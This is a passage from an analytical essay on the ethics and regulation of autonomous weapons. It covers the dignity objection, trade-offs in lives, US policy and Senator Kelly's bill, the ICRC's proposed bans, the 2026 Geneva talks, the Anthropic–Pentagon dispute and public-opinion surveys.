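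We still have a moral reason to treat weapons aimed at people as worse. To find a soldier in a village, the drone has to examine everybody there. If 20 of the 1,000 people in the village are soldiers, the other 980 are alive only because the software compared them with a target profile and found no match. Even if the software never makes a mistake, they have to live under that test, and may have to think about how they walk and what they carry. A missile searching for a frigate puts merchant crews in a somewhat similar position, but it examines hulls and radar signals, so the sailors don't have to worry about how a machine will classify their own bodies.

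The risk of mistakes considerably strengthens the distinction between targeting people and targeting ships or vehicles. Sparrow notes that even a warship can stop being a legitimate target without looking any different, for example when it has a hole below the waterline and needs all its crew to keep it afloat. But he thinks beacons that signal surrender would be more practical for ships and vehicles than for individual people, and a beacon would not help an unconscious soldier separated from his unit. A ban on aiming these weapons at people is therefore easier to defend for real weapons than for hypothetical ones that never make mistakes.

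### Can saving lives outweigh it?

Some legal systems treat dignity as absolute. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the armed forces may not shoot down a passenger aircraft that terrorists have seized to use as a weapon, even to save people on the ground. But the passengers in that case were innocent, and the state would have been using their deaths to protect others. The soldier in the village is a combatant whom the army may kill, and the objection is only to the method.

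An absolute ban is hard to accept in an emergency. Suppose ten armed men are about to massacre 200 patients in a hospital, jamming has cut every radio link, and only an autonomous drone can reach the attackers in time. The drone will certainly hit nobody else. Refusing to launch it would sacrifice the patients to protect their attackers from an undignified death. Skerker and colleagues do not say whether their objection outweighs the lives a weapon might save. Sparrow says the strength of the case for these weapons depends partly on how much weight we give to consequences.

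If the objection can be outweighed, it matters how much weight it has. Suppose a campaign will kill 200 enemy soldiers however the army fights it. Some bystanders will also die, but no more than proportionality allows. The last column assumes that letting a machine choose a lawful victim is one-hundredth as bad as a bystander's death.

| | Bystanders killed | Soldiers chosen by a machine | Combined harm |
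|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers attack | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| A person approves each drone strike | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Drones choose for themselves | 2 | 200 | 2 + (200 × 0.01) = 4 |

At this weight, the army should have a person approve each strike, even though one more bystander will die. If jamming makes approval impossible, it should let the drones choose for themselves rather than send soldiers. The dignity objection justifies sending soldiers instead of autonomous drones only if the loss of dignity in each machine-chosen death is at least one-twentieth as bad as a bystander's death, because the drones save ten bystanders and choose 200 victims. It justifies human approval if that loss is more than one two-hundredth as bad, because approval leads to only one more bystander's death. So even somebody who gives dignity very little weight has a reason to keep a person in the decision when few more people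 would die as a result.

The enemy soldiers might also prefer the drones. Suppose human soldiers would kill 200 of an enemy force of 1,000, but drones, which can risk waiting for people to surrender, would kill only 150. Each enemy soldier's chance of dying would fall from 20% to 15%, and most would probably choose to face the drones.

Sparrow rejects a similar argument about civilians. Some writers say that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone attacks to the Pakistani army's operations, which were more destructive. He answers that people who must choose between two threats to their lives have not freely consented to either. His reply is strong for civilians, whom nobody has a right to threaten, and for soldiers defending their country against an invasion. It is weaker for the invading soldiers, because the defenders are entitled to attack them by one means or the other.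 An invader who would rather face drones therefore has little reason to complain that the defenders disrespect him by using them.

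## Where have states, companies and the public drawn the line?

American policy does not require a person to help decide whether to attack, even when leaving that person out would save few lives. The ICRC would forbid some autonomous weapons even if they saved lives. Governments seldom publish moral arguments for their rules, but each rule makes sense only if some arguments about these weapons matter more than others.

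### What American policy asks for

The Department of Defense's directive requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It leaves open how much judgement is appropriate and when anyone has to exercise it. A commander who studied a map square, chose a target profile and launched a drone that nobody could recall might well comply. The wording is therefore closer to Wood's view that a competent judgement before launch can be enough than to Miller's view that someone must be able to intervene afterwards. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove. Oversight sounds more like watching an attack under way, but the word "appropriate" leaves both governments free to decide how much human involvement is enough.

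A Defense Department official gave a different account in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to launch, which is true, but critics of these weapons think that is not enough.

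The directive relies mainly on senior officials to stop bad weapons. Three of them must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. A substantial change to its software, its targets or the places where it will operate requires a new review. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or drones against incoming missiles or other equipment are exempt. The directive requires more scrutiny of weapons that attack or target people but doesn't ban them, so if the officials approved it, the military could field a drone that hunts soldiers in a town with nobody supervising it.

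The directive's approach makes sense if the main moral risk is that a weapon will not do what its users intend. It puts no kind of target off limits, so it leaves no room for the dignity objection. It also has the under secretary for research and engineering set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which involves deciding how many mistaken strikes to accept for each correct one. Outsiders can hardly check that decision, because the Pentagon has revealed little about which weapons go through the review (DefenseScoop, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and accountability concerns about these weapons.

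### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave it 90 days, until 3 September, and called for annual reviews after that. As of early December, no revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy.

The memorandum gives three reasons for adopting military AI faster: it can protect American troops, make attacks more precise and so spare civilians, and keep the United States ahead of rivals who use AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". These roughly match Strawser's argument about unnecessary risk, Arkin's argument about precision, and the arms-race argument. The memorandum's section on accountability covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. The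 memorandum protects foreign civilians only through its general requirement that AI systems comply with the law.

The memorandum's definition of "controllable" could still limit the new directive. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A strict reading would rule out a drone with no radio, because nobody can monitor it during its attack, but a looser reading would allow it if people could study what the drone hit and correct the software before the next flight.

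In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the rush to field these weapons, warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident so that an allied country would restrict or expel American forces. Even a government that cares only about its own interests should worry about this risk. But that concern gives little protection to civilians in enemy territory, because their deaths would not endanger American bases.

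Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated within six months and has to take account of what adversaries are doing. That is a good reason to review the policy every year, but not to relax a standard for avoiding civilian deaths, because a new kind of drone does not change the protection civilians are owed.

The Pentagon is reorganising to use many more of these machines. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new headquarters for drones and robots is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones.

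### "Ultimate human responsibility"

The day before the President's order, Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, introduced a bill to put the human role into law, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. It defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the situation in which the weapon is working, supervise and stop it, and ensure it complies with the law.

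This looks much closer to Miller's view, but the bill requires a way to intervene only "when appropriate given system design". If engineers leave the radio out of a drone because the enemy would jam it, the Pentagon could argue that intervention is not appropriate given the design. The design would then determine what the bill requires, even though the bill is supposed to control how weapons are designed. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that Kelly's provision would effectively override a loosened directive, but that depends a good deal on how officials interpret the phrase about system design.

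The bill would require stronger evidence. The military could not field a weapon able to attack without supervision until the Pentagon's chief tester had certified it. Independent testers would first have to try to jam and deceive it, and any significant software update would require new tests.

Such testing is expensive. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon makes a certain mistake less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without one, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If the enemy changes its decoys every month and the software changes in response, testers may have to start again every month. Simulations could provide most of the attempts, but only if the simulated decoys resemble the real ones. The office that would do this work faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons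 Rules* (2026).

Kelly's bill would also create a central record of failures and near misses, modelled on airlines' reporting systems. The record would include cases where a weapon selected a target against its commander's intentions, even if the weapon never attacked. It could supply some of the missing figures on how often autonomous weapons make mistakes, but Congress would learn about the trends in classified briefings, so the public might still not find out.

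In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of Kelly's text into the annual defence bill, together with a similar proposal from Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. The committee's version would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The committee evidently regards human responsibility as a condition for using these weapons, and is much less concerned that having more of them could make war easier to start. Kelly voted against the bill, citing its cost and a lack of transparency.

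### The ICRC's two bans

Since 2021, the ICRC has called on states to agree on new binding rules for autonomous weapons. The rules would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, the rules would limit the kinds of target and the area and duration of an attack, and would allow use only where civilians are not present. People would also have to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time.

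The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons has to be a matter of degree, because the ICRC itself says that the user of any autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike. A drone that makes a mistake in one strike out of 100 is predictable on average, though nobody can say which strike will go wrong. The ban would more plausibly cover a weapon that keeps learning after launch, or an AI agent that sets its own intermediate goals. It rests on the idea that people can be responsible only for what they could roughly foresee, so the ICRC would keep armies from using weapons whose behavior they can't foresee, rather than look for someone to blame after one kills.

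The ban on attacking people is based on both the dignity objection and the practical difficulty of telling who is a lawful target. The dignity objection would remain even if software became excellent at recognising surrender. People who are unmoved by that objection still have reason enough to support the ban, because current software is likely to make mistakes.

Four examples show how differently the rules work.

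| | Ship's gun firing at missiles while a person watches | Missile hunting warships, with nobody able to stop it | Drone hunting soldiers in a town, with nobody able to stop it | Software proposing people for an officer to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American directive | Allowed without senior review | Allowed if senior officials approve | Allowed if senior officials approve | Not an autonomous weapon |
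| Kelly's bill | Allowed | Allowed if the chief tester certifies it | Allowed if the chief tester certifies it | Must allow human responsibility, but needs no certificate |
| ICRC proposal | Allowed within limits | Doubtful, since people should be able to step in | Banned | Not an autonomous weapon |

The ICRC's rules give little weight to the harm that can come from not using a weapon. In the earlier example of the hospital massacre, they would forbid the one weapon that could save the patients. A supporter can answer that if the ban had an exception for emergencies, every army would claim to be in one, and that a simple rule that is occasionally too strict will save more people than a flexible one that nobody obeys. That is plausible, and the treaty against anti-personnel mines works the same way. But this argument justifies the ban by its results, so evidence that the results are bad would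 weaken it.

### Geneva, November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty under which states restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026, and many hoped to begin negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a decision. Jurist reports that the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because major military powers, including the United States and Russia, were opposed.

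The members agreed instead that a group of government experts would draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will not decide whether it will be binding until the drafting ends. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots complained that the compromise would delay a ban on weapons that attack people. The new American command is due to start work about halfway through the drafting.

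Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. On the ICRC's strict reading, that law does forbid a great deal, including most uses of a drone to hunt people in a town. But Russia does not accept that reading, which makes its argument less convincing. The argument also depends on the idea that a weapon is acceptable as long as its users obey rules written for soldiers. That leaves out the dignity objection and the danger of two armies' machines triggering attacks by each other.

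The United States preferred voluntary norms, which states can adopt quickly and adjust as the technology changes. But under voluntary norms, the two rivals in the earlier example would still have an incentive to field the weapons. A treaty would remove that incentive only if each side could check that the other was complying. That is difficult because the same drone can wait for a pilot's approval or attack without it, depending on its software.

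Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Being open to negotiation falls well short of supporting a ban, and some of those states may have no such weapons to give up. But many of them are more likely to be attacked with autonomous weapons than to use them. These states' views therefore carry some moral weight under Simpson and Müller's principle that a risk must be justifiable to each person who bears it. The consensus rule, however, gives most power to the states that expect to use the weapons.

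### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon but would not allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that companies accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February the Pentagon rejected its conditions, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026).

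Anthropic refused mostly because the technology was not ready. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that month that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, but he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. He objected to mass surveillance on principle, because he thought it incompatible with democratic values. Anthropic therefore did not adopt the dignity objection, and its objection to the weapons could disappear if the models improved enough.

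Tests of language models on the law of war from the same winter support the claim of unreliability, since even the best model, one of Anthropic's, sometimes recommended something unlawful. But an objection based on reliability is incomplete until someone specifies how reliable a model must be and who decides when it has reached that level. The word "fully" also needs explaining, because the Pentagon counts a supervised air-defence gun as autonomous and Anthropic may not have meant to exclude one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a general lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

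The government responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and telling agencies to stop using the company's products, but a federal judge temporarily blocked both measures, according to Hoodline (2026), which draws on news agency reports. The June memorandum, which names no company, requires contracts to ensure that no supplier can prevent the use of an AI system that American troops depend on. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy.

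The government's position has a good moral argument behind it. Voters can remove a president who misuses force, but not the head of a technology company, and soldiers could die if a supplier switched off an air-defence system during an attack. This argument is strong against letting a company keep such a switch, but much weaker against a company that declines in advance to sell its product for one purpose, because the army knows about the restriction and can look for another supplier. It may also be useful that engineers and their employers can still refuse when fewer soldiers are in a position to refuse a wicked order.

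Having the authority to use a model does not make the model reliable. The Pentagon could have answered Anthropic by publishing a required error rate and promising to test the models against it. "Any lawful use" instead lets the military decide how reliable a model must be. Human Rights Watch took the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits as a clear sign that it is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The rejection is evidence of that, but a government might also refuse to let suppliers set limits while keeping strict limits of its own.

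Anthropic's condition also did not restrict many lethal uses of AI. Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran in 2026. Early in that war, an American missile hit a girls' school and killed 175 people. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer cite, blames the Maven targeting system and the officials behind it much more than Claude. Maven reportedly relied on information from when the school was part of a military compound. "People failed to update a database," Baker wrote. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike if an officer approved it. CSIS proposes treating the whole process from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which could bring software like Maven under the same rules.

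### What public conscience can show

Since 1899, the law of war has included a clause, proposed by the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens, for cases that no treaty covers. In its modern form, it keeps people under the protection of established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners argue that autonomous weapons are such a case. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon illegal by itself or only helps them interpret other rules.

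In a 28-country Ipsos survey for campaigners, published in 2021, 61% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 21% were in favour. Among the opponents, 66% said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, or about 40% of everyone asked (0.61 × 0.66). Many people therefore seem to object on principle as well as out of fear of mistakes, which is a stronger position than Anthropic's.

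However, these opinions can shift with how the question is asked. In an experiment published in 2016 by Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the 2023 directive at the Pentagon, Americans became more supportive of autonomous weapons when told that other countries were developing them or that the weapons would protect American troops. A poll that mentions no alternatives therefore measures a first reaction, and people could have a good reason to change their minds, such as protecting troops.

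Even a settled majority can be wrong. In an August 1945 Gallup poll, which did not survey the Japanese, 85% of Americans approved of dropping atomic bombs on Japanese cities. If public conscience meant majority opinion, the bombings would have been consistent with it, even though they killed well over 100,000 people, most of them civilians.

How much a poll can prove depends on which argument it is meant to support. Sparrow thinks a way of killing can be degrading because people commonly see it as degrading, and public opinion is direct evidence for that claim. It is much weaker evidence for the claim that a machine can never give a person due respect, because popular agreement cannot settle whether an argument is valid. It is hardly evidence at all about whether drones make fewer mistakes than soldiers, which most people have no way of knowing.

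A better survey would ask people to choose between an attack by soldiers, drone strikes that a person approves, and strikes by drones that select their own targets, with the expected deaths given for each. By varying the numbers, researchers could find out how many extra deaths people would accept to keep a person in the decision. They could offer the same choices to soldiers, and to civilians in towns that drones have attacked. The answers would not show who was right, but they would show whether people still want a limit on these weapons when they know how many more people could die because of it, and who those people would be.
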